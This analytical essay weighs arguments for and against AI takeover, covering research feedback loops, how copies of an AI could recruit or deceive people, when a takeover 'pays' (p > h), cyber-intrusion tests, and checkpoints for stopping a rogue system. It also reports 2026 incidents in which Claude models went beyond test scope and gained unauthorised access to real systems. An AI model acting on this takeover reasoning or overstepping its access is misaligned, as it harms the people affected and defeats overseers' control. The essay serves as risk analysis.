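Models have learned from much of the text on the public internet, so developers increasingly pay for new data. invertedpassion describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that builds practice exercises for AI. For example, to teach a model about buying companies across borders, a supplier hires someone who does it for a living. The expert helps build a realistic office, with documents and spreadsheets, and writes rules for scoring the model's work. AI can now help with much of this, including interviewing the expert.

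That help makes data a weaker limit than it was, but experts are still needed, and their time may become the bottleneck for skills that aren't written down anywhere. Data is less of an obstacle for research on AI itself, because the companies produce records of that work every day.

Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress speeds this up. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now rises ninefold, which is twice as many doublings. If the return to research is 1, research inputs also have to rise ninefold a year to sustain this. If staff and chips still supply a threefold rise, AI has to supply another threefold rise every year. An AI that made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving would cause a burst of progress that faded.

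So far AI may be keeping up. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview and now report about twelvefold. That increase would be fast enough if the numbers could be trusted. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, and the finding doesn't rule out limits that take more than a year to appear.

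The last limit is training time. Training runs can last three months or more, and research can't shorten a run that has already started, but companies choose how long their runs last. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company could also train a slightly smaller model in two weeks, or keep the same base model and improve only the later stages of training. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeover scenario that takes days, but a weak reason to doubt one that takes a year, because a dozen 29-day runs fit in a year.

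### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The most detailed sceptical case of 2026, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (late September), combines several of these limits. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

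Naam starts from the fact that models do much worse in real research than on benchmarks. He then argues that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Better AI may be one of those resources. On this view, AI could contribute a lot to research without speeding it up, because the contribution only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

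Naam takes the strength of the loop from the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Their inputs give a strength of 0.56, so the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger to reach 1. A shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The strength is the product of three numbers, so a larger shortfall requires at least one of them to be smaller. The productivity gain is the easiest of the three to dispute, so the next table varies it and keeps the rest of their calculation the same.

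| AI makes researchers | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as productive | 0.11 | 9.4 times |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 0.37 | 2.7 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 0.94 | 1.1 times |

Naam's range therefore matches a productivity gain of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times. Other combinations also fall within his range. For example, if AI doubled productivity and research inputs grew tenfold a year rather than threefold, the loop would have to be 7.4 times stronger. These assumptions are reasonable for a sceptic who distrusts staff surveys and sees how much AI companies are spending. But they are Naam's side of the argument, so "5 to 10 times" should not be cited as the economists' finding.

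### Whether the November findings overturn it

Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. METR has since found progress at about twice the old rate, and it had data on unreleased models that Naam could not have seen.

The range of 5 to 10 is also much harder to defend. A productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times is too small to have caused most of a doubling. Even on Tadepalli's less dramatic reading, in which research chips grow in step with labour, a gain of around 2.5 times leaves the loop 2.7 times too weak. Assuming faster growth in research inputs would widen the gap again, but a sceptic who uses the input growth of 2026 also has to use that year's faster progress, and the two largely cancel out.

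The narrower claim, that the loop has not yet been shown to sustain itself, still holds. Cotra's tenfold gain puts the loop's strength just below the threshold, and this overstates it, because the calculation still uses the 16-point gap between two older models. If the models behind the tenfold gain are 22 points ahead, the strength falls to 0.68. Naam's whole case would hold if the acceleration were only 1.1 times, METR's lowest estimate, or if other changes at Anthropic turned out to have caused most of it.

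Naam asked for better data and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. A sceptic who wants to keep the original figure now has to explain what is wrong with METR's estimate or what besides AI caused the doubling.

### Growing inputs or a loop that feeds itself

A proponent still has to explain how much of the doubling would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing. Better AI brings in more money, which buys chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

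This is a real feedback loop, and it can make progress speed up for years. But it depends on customers, investors, chip factories and power stations, so their pace limits it. It therefore isn't self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue without them.

Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI triples the effective labour of a company's researchers and new revenue triples their computing power, software progress becomes three times as fast. With the same AI and no new chips, it would become only 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). Staff who saw progress triple would probably credit the AI with the whole increase.

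Anthropic's proposal to publish how it allocates computing power would help to separate the two. So would a longer version of METR's pilot, in which a research team keeps the same chips for a year and receives each new model as it arrives. If the team's progress kept speeding up, that would be direct evidence of a self-reinforcing loop.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI safety should revolve around this debate. When publishing Naam's essay, Smith had already written in the introduction that AI would soon be far beyond people in most respects with or without an explosion. That is a fair point about where AI ends up, but the source of the acceleration matters a great deal for deciding how to slow it down. A limit on chips for research, which Tadepalli's analysis supports, would quickly slow progress that depends on buying more chips.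 A limit on new chips would come too late if the loop can sustain itself on the chips a company already owns.

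## Testing whether a far more capable system could take control

Even if an AI system became far more capable than people, by whatever route, it would take control only if it had a motive and the means to do so, and if people failed to stop it. Critics have written most about the means.

### Steps that intelligence cannot skip

In 2022 James Fodor criticised three accounts of AI takeover, by Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Between them, these accounts describe a very capable AI speeding up science, developing new weapons and getting people to work for it. Fodor thought they didn't explain in enough detail how each step would happen.

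He pointed out that researchers publish more than a hundred times as many academic articles a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet scientific and economic progress has not obviously accelerated. He concluded that progress depends heavily on things other than the number and intelligence of researchers, such as data, instruments and institutions. Nobody can learn chemistry the way AlphaZero mastered Go, by playing against itself.

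The publication record is weaker evidence than it looks because it also fits Jones's model, in which ideas get harder to find. Under that model, a sudden hundredfold increase in effort would still speed up progress for a while. In mathematics, where thinking was the main obstacle, AI had sped up progress enormously by 2026.

Fodor is more convincing about things that somebody has to build and test. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. If thinking had taken up half of the F-35's fifteen years, and an AI had done it instantly, the aircraft would still have taken about seven and a half years.

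The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, doubts that an AI could simulate the tests instead. However intelligent it was, an AI could not work out general relativity from a few webcam frames of a falling apple, because the frames contain no detectable sign that masses attract each other. Even the right data may not be enough, because an exact quantum calculation for just a few atoms would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead and check them by experiment. A plan that relies on new technology would therefore probably involve trial and error, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

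These objections refute a story in which an AI invents a decisive weapon over a weekend. They are much weaker against *AI 2027*, in which the takeover lasts more than two years and governments help build the robot factories. They don't apply at all to a system that needs only existing machines, networks and weapons.

### One genius or millions of copies

The usual argument that a more intelligent AI would rule humans is that humans rule other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace (2022) thinks this gets the history wrong in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person's advantage comes from living in a society that has accumulated knowledge and can coordinate millions of people.

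If so, an AI somewhat more intelligent than any person would be no match for a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace also points out that people will have AI tools of their own. An AI that makes strategic plans has to outdo people using the best planning software, who are much stronger opponents than people working unaided.

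titotal adds an argument from specialisation. The winner of an Olympic triathlon is rarely a champion at swimming, cycling or running alone, and would lose a relay race against three specialists. By the same logic, a general AI would lose to a group of specialised humans and AI systems. A reader who agreed with titotal argued that an AI would have to be close to the best in the world at strategy, persuasion, engineering, computer security and more, and that no human comes near this.

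But people specialise largely because training takes years and each person has only one body and one lifetime. A developer can train one model on many subjects and then run as many copies as the chips allow. Another reader replied to titotal that the skills needed to seize control overlap with those needed to run a multinational company, a job people will want AI to do. The triathlon comparison is still a good reason to expect the best system at any one task to be a specialist. But a general system could lose to a specialist at every task and still win overall if the specialists failed to work together or if it could use them as tools.

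The ability to copy AI systems is also the best reply to Grace's point about society. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. If AI systems with roughly human skills wanted to disempower humanity, and there were about as many of them as people, then "we've got a civilization-level problem".

The numbers are large because training a model takes far more computation than running one. The 100,000 chips that could train a leading model in 29 days together perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. If one copy needs 10^13 operations a second to work at about a person's speed, the same chips can run

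4 × 10^19 ÷ 10^13 = 4,000,000 copies

Companies usually use their chips less efficiently when running a model than when training it, so the true number of copies could be several times lower. Karnofsky estimated a far higher number, several hundred million copies running for a year, because he assumed a model that took far more computation to train.

Four million expert workers would resemble a society, and they could share what they learn much faster than people do. But Grace asks how much of this labour would serve the AI's own aims. If the copies spent 1 per cent of their time on a plan of their own, that would equal 40,000 full-time workers, fewer than half as many as worked on the Manhattan Project. They would also have to hide this work while running on somebody else's computers. The number of copies makes Karnofsky's case much stronger than one about a lone genius, provided that the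 copies share a goal and nobody checks what most of them do.

### Hired help and systems already in charge

Even millions of copies of an AI would have no bodies of their own. Fodor argued that the most powerful leaders in history, such as Napoleon, rose partly through personal presence, which an AI communicating by text or video would lack. An AI that worked through a human figurehead would depend on that person's loyalty. Governments can also freeze money and blockade territory. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls a large state, has great difficulty imposing his will on neighbouring countries.

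Karnofsky replies that an AI could recruit people through payment, promises, threats or deception. Fodor's examples are leaders who needed devoted followers, but most employees do ordinary jobs for pay and know little about their employer's long-term plans, so an AI could get a good deal done without inspiring anyone.

The problem with this approach is the number of helpers it needs. Suppose each helper has a 1 per cent chance of noticing something alarming and reporting it. With 100 helpers, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100), and with 500 it is more than 99 per cent. In reality, the helpers' chances of reporting would not be independent, and a report helps only if somebody acts on it, as the whistleblower's experience in *AI 2027* shows. Still, a conspiracy large enough to overpower a country would be hard to keep secret.

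A better answer to Fodor is that people may give the AI the means to take control. A system that already runs factories, manages a company's computers and advises ministers doesn't have to acquire those powers itself. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gains power this way, as do the AIs in the slow takeover stories. The fifteen years it takes to develop a fighter aircraft are then no obstacle, because people spend those years building what the AI will later control.

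This answer assumes that people will hand over power to systems they have little reason to trust. Grace expects distrust to limit the use of AI wherever trustworthiness matters and people with simpler tools would do nearly as well. That seems right for nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring for ordinary work, where companies hand over to AI whatever saves money. Anthropic already lets Claude lead part of its research and development.

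### What the December 2026 cyber tests add

Breaking into computers is the means with the best evidence. It needs no hands or factories, and Branwen's story depends on it.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

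| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares this with April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network. Models progressed from the easier network to the harder one in less than eight months.

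The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching, the developer's safeguards against hacking were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with a good security team might have noticed an intruder long before 15 hours had passed. The missing safeguards matter less for a takeover scenario than for ordinary crime, because a takeover scenario often begins inside the AI developer, where staff may use models without them.

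In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra still failed to breach well-protected targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that use real software and hardware. The model succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy ones, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

So an AI system can now break into a reasonably secure company network without help. A thousand attempts at the median cost would total $168,000, a small sum for a company or a successful criminal. But having access to many networks is still far from controlling a country. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and nobody has yet measured whether attackers or defenders gain more.

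An AI system would also have to keep itself running. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for agents operating without authorisation. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one, but could not have made it very robust. Those agents were older than the models that beat Zero Energy, so the finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment probably still holds, but whether they could make one very robust needs testing again.

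### Whether a capable system would want control

A common objection is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. titotal points out that billions of humans have general intelligence and almost none try to take over the world. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

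The standard reply accepts that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises this reply as the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. An instrumental goal is one that is useful as a step toward another goal. Whatever an AI system's final goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. A system told to keep a port running can't do so after a shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid one even if it doesn't fear death or love power.

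This reply also weakens Mitchell's argument. A system might understand human values perfectly well without acting on them, as a fraudster understands honesty.

Grace accepts that resources help with most goals but sees several gaps between that claim and a takeover. One is that a system can have a goal in a weaker or stronger sense. Systems that keep a room at 20 degrees could range from a thermostat to a system that considers every possible action and always picks the one that does most for the temperature, which might include buying a mining empire to pay for better insulation. The claim about resources is alarming for the second kind of system. Many useful systems could be closer to the thermostat, pursuing a goal in familiar circumstances without looking for every opportunity to advance it.

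Buyers may well prefer such systems. Grace notes that employers often want staff who follow the rules rather than ones who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. But there is also demand for AI that can finish long projects alone, since an agent that stops at every unfamiliar obstacle is of limited use. Nobody knows how far this demand will push developers toward more dangerous systems.

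Another gap is how far into the future the system's goals extend. Someone who cares only about winning the current game of chess has no reason to save money for later lessons. Similarly, an AI system whose goals end with today's task has little reason to influence what happens next year. Training might still produce longer-lasting goals, either by accident or because a developer wants an agent that plans years ahead.

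The most important gap Grace identifies is that taking over may require far more effort than an agent's goals justify. For example, Grace would like romance, and taking over the universe might help, but the effort would be far out of proportion to the goal. The same is true of nearly every human goal. Whether it is also true of an AI's goals depends on how easily the AI could take over.

A simple calculation makes this clearer. Suppose a system expects to achieve a share h of what it wants by cooperating with people. A takeover would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and the chance of success is p. The expected result of the attempt is p, so it pays only if

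p > h

If the system's goal is to run a warehouse well and people are happy to let it, h might be 0.95, and an attempt to take control would make sense only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. If the goal is to do as much mathematics as possible with all the computers on Earth, people will allow it only a tiny share of those computers. With h at 0.01, an attempt would make sense even with a 2 per cent chance of success.

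The calculation covers only systems that weigh their options this way and don't care how they reach their goals. A system that valued honesty for its own sake might refuse whatever the odds. The inequality also shows why good behaviour from current models is limited evidence about future ones. As a system becomes more capable, p rises, and cooperation may stop being the better way to reach the same goal.

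The outcome then depends on how far an AI's goals would differ from what people want. Yudkowsky once argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that leaving out a whole value is a mistake people make when listing values from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but a model trained on photographs almost never does. An AI that learns human values from a huge number of examples may likewise get them nearly right.

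This is a good answer to the original argument, but it assumes the system adopts the values in the examples. Grace concedes that a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share those values could have almost any other values. Emergent misalignment also counts against the comparison with faces, because in that case a small fault in training had very wide effects.

Grace finally applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that nobody can specify perfectly, and they can do far more than any individual, yet they haven't destroyed humanity. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or leave. This difference matters, so the argument for takeover has to rest partly on AI not needing human staff. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but that there is no good case for calling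 it overwhelmingly likely.

### How far present models can be ruled safe

Several incidents in 2026 tested these ideas in practice. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

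In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious.

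The incidents resemble the instrumental argument on a very small scale, in which a system working on an assigned task does something its overseers didn't want, and they can be explained without a wish for power. The four cases of mistaken access are weaker evidence, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may think it is doing what people asked. The nine runs are stronger evidence, and 9 out of 43 is too many to dismiss as a rare accident. But going too far in a hacking exercise is still very different from pursuing a lasting plan against human control.

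Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, partly because the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and partly because severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These reasons are separate, since the first would hold even if a model had bad goals and the second even if it were extremely capable.

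METR's reviewers trusted the first defence much more than the second. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

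The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusion. If anything, the criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it.

METR accepted models' limited capability as reassurance, but that limit will stop protecting people once capability grows. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. A failure to prove that a model is safe is not evidence that it is plotting, and a sceptic who says that present models are harmless is probably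 right about takeover. But the sceptic needs a reason other than weakness to say the same about their successors.

### Whether people would get several chances to stop it

Many sceptics accept that a dangerous AI is possible but expect people to stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice to anyone worried about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn the computers off.

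Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in premises. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints:

- People build it.
- They give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and chips.
- They develop a fully automated economy.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

People can intervene at each checkpoint, so the right decision at one of them can prevent the catastrophe. Blake Richards and colleagues added in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity as long as it depended on people for electricity and chips.

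Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a system once it became superintelligent. It could make money, persuade people and break into networks without permission, and it would expect attempts to shut it down. Power grids and finance might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do enormous harm.

Some of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as far surpassing humans in virtually every domain, which includes persuasion and planning. The later checkpoints would be harder to pass for a system that was superb at research and hacking but poor at managing people. Such a system would also need chip factories, which take years to build and employ thousands of people.

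Swoboda and colleagues think the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build the system, seems more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and to cooperate to stop everyone from doing so. Recognising the danger may be hard because new abilities can be difficult to predict and developers still understand little of how their models work. On cooperation, they cite the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which no leading company joined.

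The record since then is somewhat better. Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. In September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). People do respond to warnings, but two companies slowing some of their training is far from an agreement that binds everyone.

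The value of a checkpoint depends heavily on how long people have to use it. Suppose three years of progress at the present rate separate the first clear warning from a system nobody could stop, and that confirming the warning, agreeing on a response and enforcing it would take six months.

| Pace of progress | Time available | Complete responses that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 36 months | 6 |
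| 3 times as fast | 12 months | 2 |
| 10 times as fast | 3.6 months | 0 |
| 30 times as fast | 1.2 months | 0 |

At the present rate of progress, people could get the response wrong five times and still succeed. At ten times that rate, which is within the range of Forethought's simulation, they would have to start responding before the warning came. The checkpoints argument is therefore strong against a slow takeoff but weak against a very fast one, unless governments and companies have agreed in advance what would make them stop. Such an agreement could cut the response time from six months to a few days.

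titotal thinks failed takeovers would serve as warnings too. Many AI systems might want control before any of them could win it. One that expected a more powerful rival with different goals to appear soon might strike early and lose. The public would be horrified, governments would tighten controls, and the next attempt would be harder. Critics reply that somebody would simply build a more capable system afterwards. titotal's answer is that it would face a world better prepared for it, so the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than the attackers do. That again depends on speed, because a lesson that takes a year to learn is no help against a successor that arrives in a month.

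Well-behaved AI could speed up the defence. titotal imagines a thousand safe systems ready to stop every rogue one. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that this protection has to last, because every later system must either be safe or be stopped by those already running. The defenders also have to be different enough from one another. If three independent monitors each miss one attempt in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. Three copies of the same model may miss the same attempts, so together they could miss as many as one in ten.

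A slow rise gives people more time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Noah Smith thinks AI may become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. During a slow rise, people would reach each checkpoint while the technology was making them richer, and each year of relying on it would make it harder to switch off. A hospital that has used an AI system for a month can go back to its old methods, but after ten years it may no longer employ anyone who remembers them. In that case, the useful checkpoints are the ordinary decisions about which jobs to hand over and whether to keep people who can still do them.

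## Sorting dismissals from arguments

Many people reject takeover scenarios without considering any of these questions. In 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she couldn't suppress her laughter. The AI researcher David Krueger recalled the scene in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) and said the worry was not crazy.

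Someone who laughs at a takeover scenario hasn't said which premise is false, so laughter is a dismissal, but it may still be a sensible first reaction. Krueger points out in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* that nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which claims deserve attention. The case for AI takeover fails several good rules of thumb. Technology doomsayers have usually been wrong, the claim is extreme and hard to test, and it doesn't fit most people's experience of AI. Krueger concedes that the people making the claim can look like flat-earthers at first glance.

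These rules help someone decide whether to look at the arguments, but they count for much less once the person has looked. Similarly, a doctor who rightly assumes that most headaches are harmless stops relying on that assumption once there is a scan to read.

### A procedure for "that is absurd"

1. State the dismissal in the speaker's own words.
2. Find the premise it could stand for.
3. Test that premise.
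4. Keep whatever survives.

Finding the premise is the hard part. It may deny one of the six claims in the takeover chain, or it may concern the odds before anyone looks at the evidence, the reliability of the people giving the warning, or whether the subject is worth anyone's time.

Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. The word alone is a dismissal, but Pinker gives reasons for it, which Alexander (2026) quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

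Pinker's first reason challenges the claim about generality. The weak transfer in the training experiments supports him, although the leading models are already broad. His second reason implies a limit on how fast an AI could develop new physical technology, but it applies much less to hacking. So he still has a real argument about speed. Alexander's main reply is that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that at some point they will surpass people. That is a good answer to someone who thinks AI can never surpass people, but it doesn't show that the rise will be fast.

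### "It is science fiction"

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of discussing "sci-fi scenarios" without engaging with the technical details. But he also supplies a premise when he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that doing so would take many innovations beyond making language models larger.

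Nobody has published a recipe, so the first part stands. But the companies expect AI to help find the missing innovations, and Newport rejects this as an idea from the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't show whether the improvement loop is now strong enough to work. Epoch AI's trial would support Newport better, because two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

There is also a good reason to distrust ideas that resemble films. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 predictions are sound, and that a tenth of the sound ones and a tenth of the unsound ones would make good films. The public hears about the predictions that are sound or would make good films. That gives it 100 filmable predictions, of which 10 are sound, and 90 others, all of which are sound. Among the predictions the public hears about, being filmable is strong evidence that a prediction is unsound, even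 though filmable predictions are just as likely as the rest to be sound among the original 1,000.

This effect fades once people examine the reasons for a prediction, because they no longer have to judge it by how they heard about it. This particular prediction also didn't originate in Hollywood. Krueger cites Alan Turing's warning that people should expect "machines to take control", and Good was a mathematician.

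### "It is a religion"

Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes the arrival of superintelligence as "an article of faith" in some AI safety circles. One premise behind the comparison to faith is that people in these circles believe superintelligence is coming because their friends do. If so, their agreement is weak evidence, because a hundred people persuaded by the same book still have only one argument between them.

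That is a good reason not to treat the number of people who agree within a close community as evidence, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The comparison with religion also fits some people less well than others. The AI 2027 team, for example, graded its own predictions in public and moved its dates in both directions as evidence came in.

Newport's essay has a better argument. He imagines someone lecturing a bioethics conference on how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, when nobody has shown that cloning one is possible. A commenter who studies AI safety, and who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, accepted the comparison but changed the scenario. In the commenter's version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and disagree mainly about whether it will take 5 years or 15, so a talk about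 fences is sensible.

Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. That is out of date, since models now complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

Pinker made a related complaint, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval. He accused the community of building long chains of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a fair criticism of many takeover stories, but it becomes an argument against a particular story when the critic says which assumption is dubious.

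### "Past predictions of doom failed"

In 1014 Archbishop Wulfstan of York preached that the world was "nearing the end". Martin Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, retells the episode to make a point about today's warnings. Other people cite overpopulation or global cooling, and one cites coffee.

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to find a good argument in the coffee example. It might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. Or it might mean that the world never ends, but most of the failed warnings never said it would, and some predictions of mass death came true. People also underestimated some dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions in Europe before 1914. A list of false alarms is useful only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers,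 and Alexander doubts that anyone has established this. Even the coffee example is weak, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee houses did help to organise some revolutions.

The remaining argument is about starting odds. In Bayes's rule, the odds of a claim after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, evidence that is 20 times more likely if a scenario is true than if it is false multiplies the scenario's odds by 20.

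| Probability before the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |

Two people can agree about the evidence and still reach very different conclusions if they start with different odds. A sceptic who relies on low starting odds should give a number and say which past cases it comes from.

The starting probability depends on which past cases are counted. If 90 of 100 past warnings about new technologies were false, the starting probability is 10 per cent, which is high for a catastrophe. All past prophecies of human extinction have failed, but nobody would be alive to count one that had come true. The record is much more useful for judging the claim about speed. No technology has ever transformed the world within a year, which is a good reason to start with a low probability that AI will.

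Another reason for low odds is that living standards have risen, with interruptions, for about 12,000 years. But growth has also sped up over that period, and one curve fitted to the record reaches infinite output in 2047. Someone who relies on the long trend has to explain why they expect the rise to continue without the acceleration.

### "I cannot imagine how it would happen"

One of Newport's readers argued that an AI has no physical presence, and complained that these stories "never describe HOW AI is going to kill us all". The complaint could mean that no path exists, or that every path the reader has seen includes an implausible step. A single coherent path refutes the first claim. People who run factories for an AI, or accept its money, would give it a physical presence. The second claim is a proper argument once the critic names the implausible step.

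*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) shows how to sort dismissals from arguments. It breaks a takeover lasting minutes to weeks into six linked conditions, so that people who disagree can say which one they doubt. Luuk himself doubts that an AI could discover new physical technology rapidly. In his simulation, an agent that always chose the best available experiment still needed about 95 times as long to finish when each experiment took 100 times as long. This result largely follows from the assumptions he built into the simulation, but his doubt is specific enough to test. He accepts that it is weaker for purely digital work such as hacking.

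### How well disbelief has predicted AI progress

A feeling that something is absurd could be useful evidence, even if nobody can explain it, as long as such feelings are usually right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the best test of this so far. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people for predictions about global threats. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

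| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

About one in 43 events given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen, so the forecasters' miss on the Olympiad alone could have been bad luck. Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain by luck, although they are not independent, because faster AI progress in general caused all of them.

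Individual sceptics did no better. In a 2022 debate, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander reports that Pinker expected larger models to keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 soon got that sum right. The tournament is better evidence because the institute fixed its questions in advance, whereas Alexander picked these examples to win an argument.

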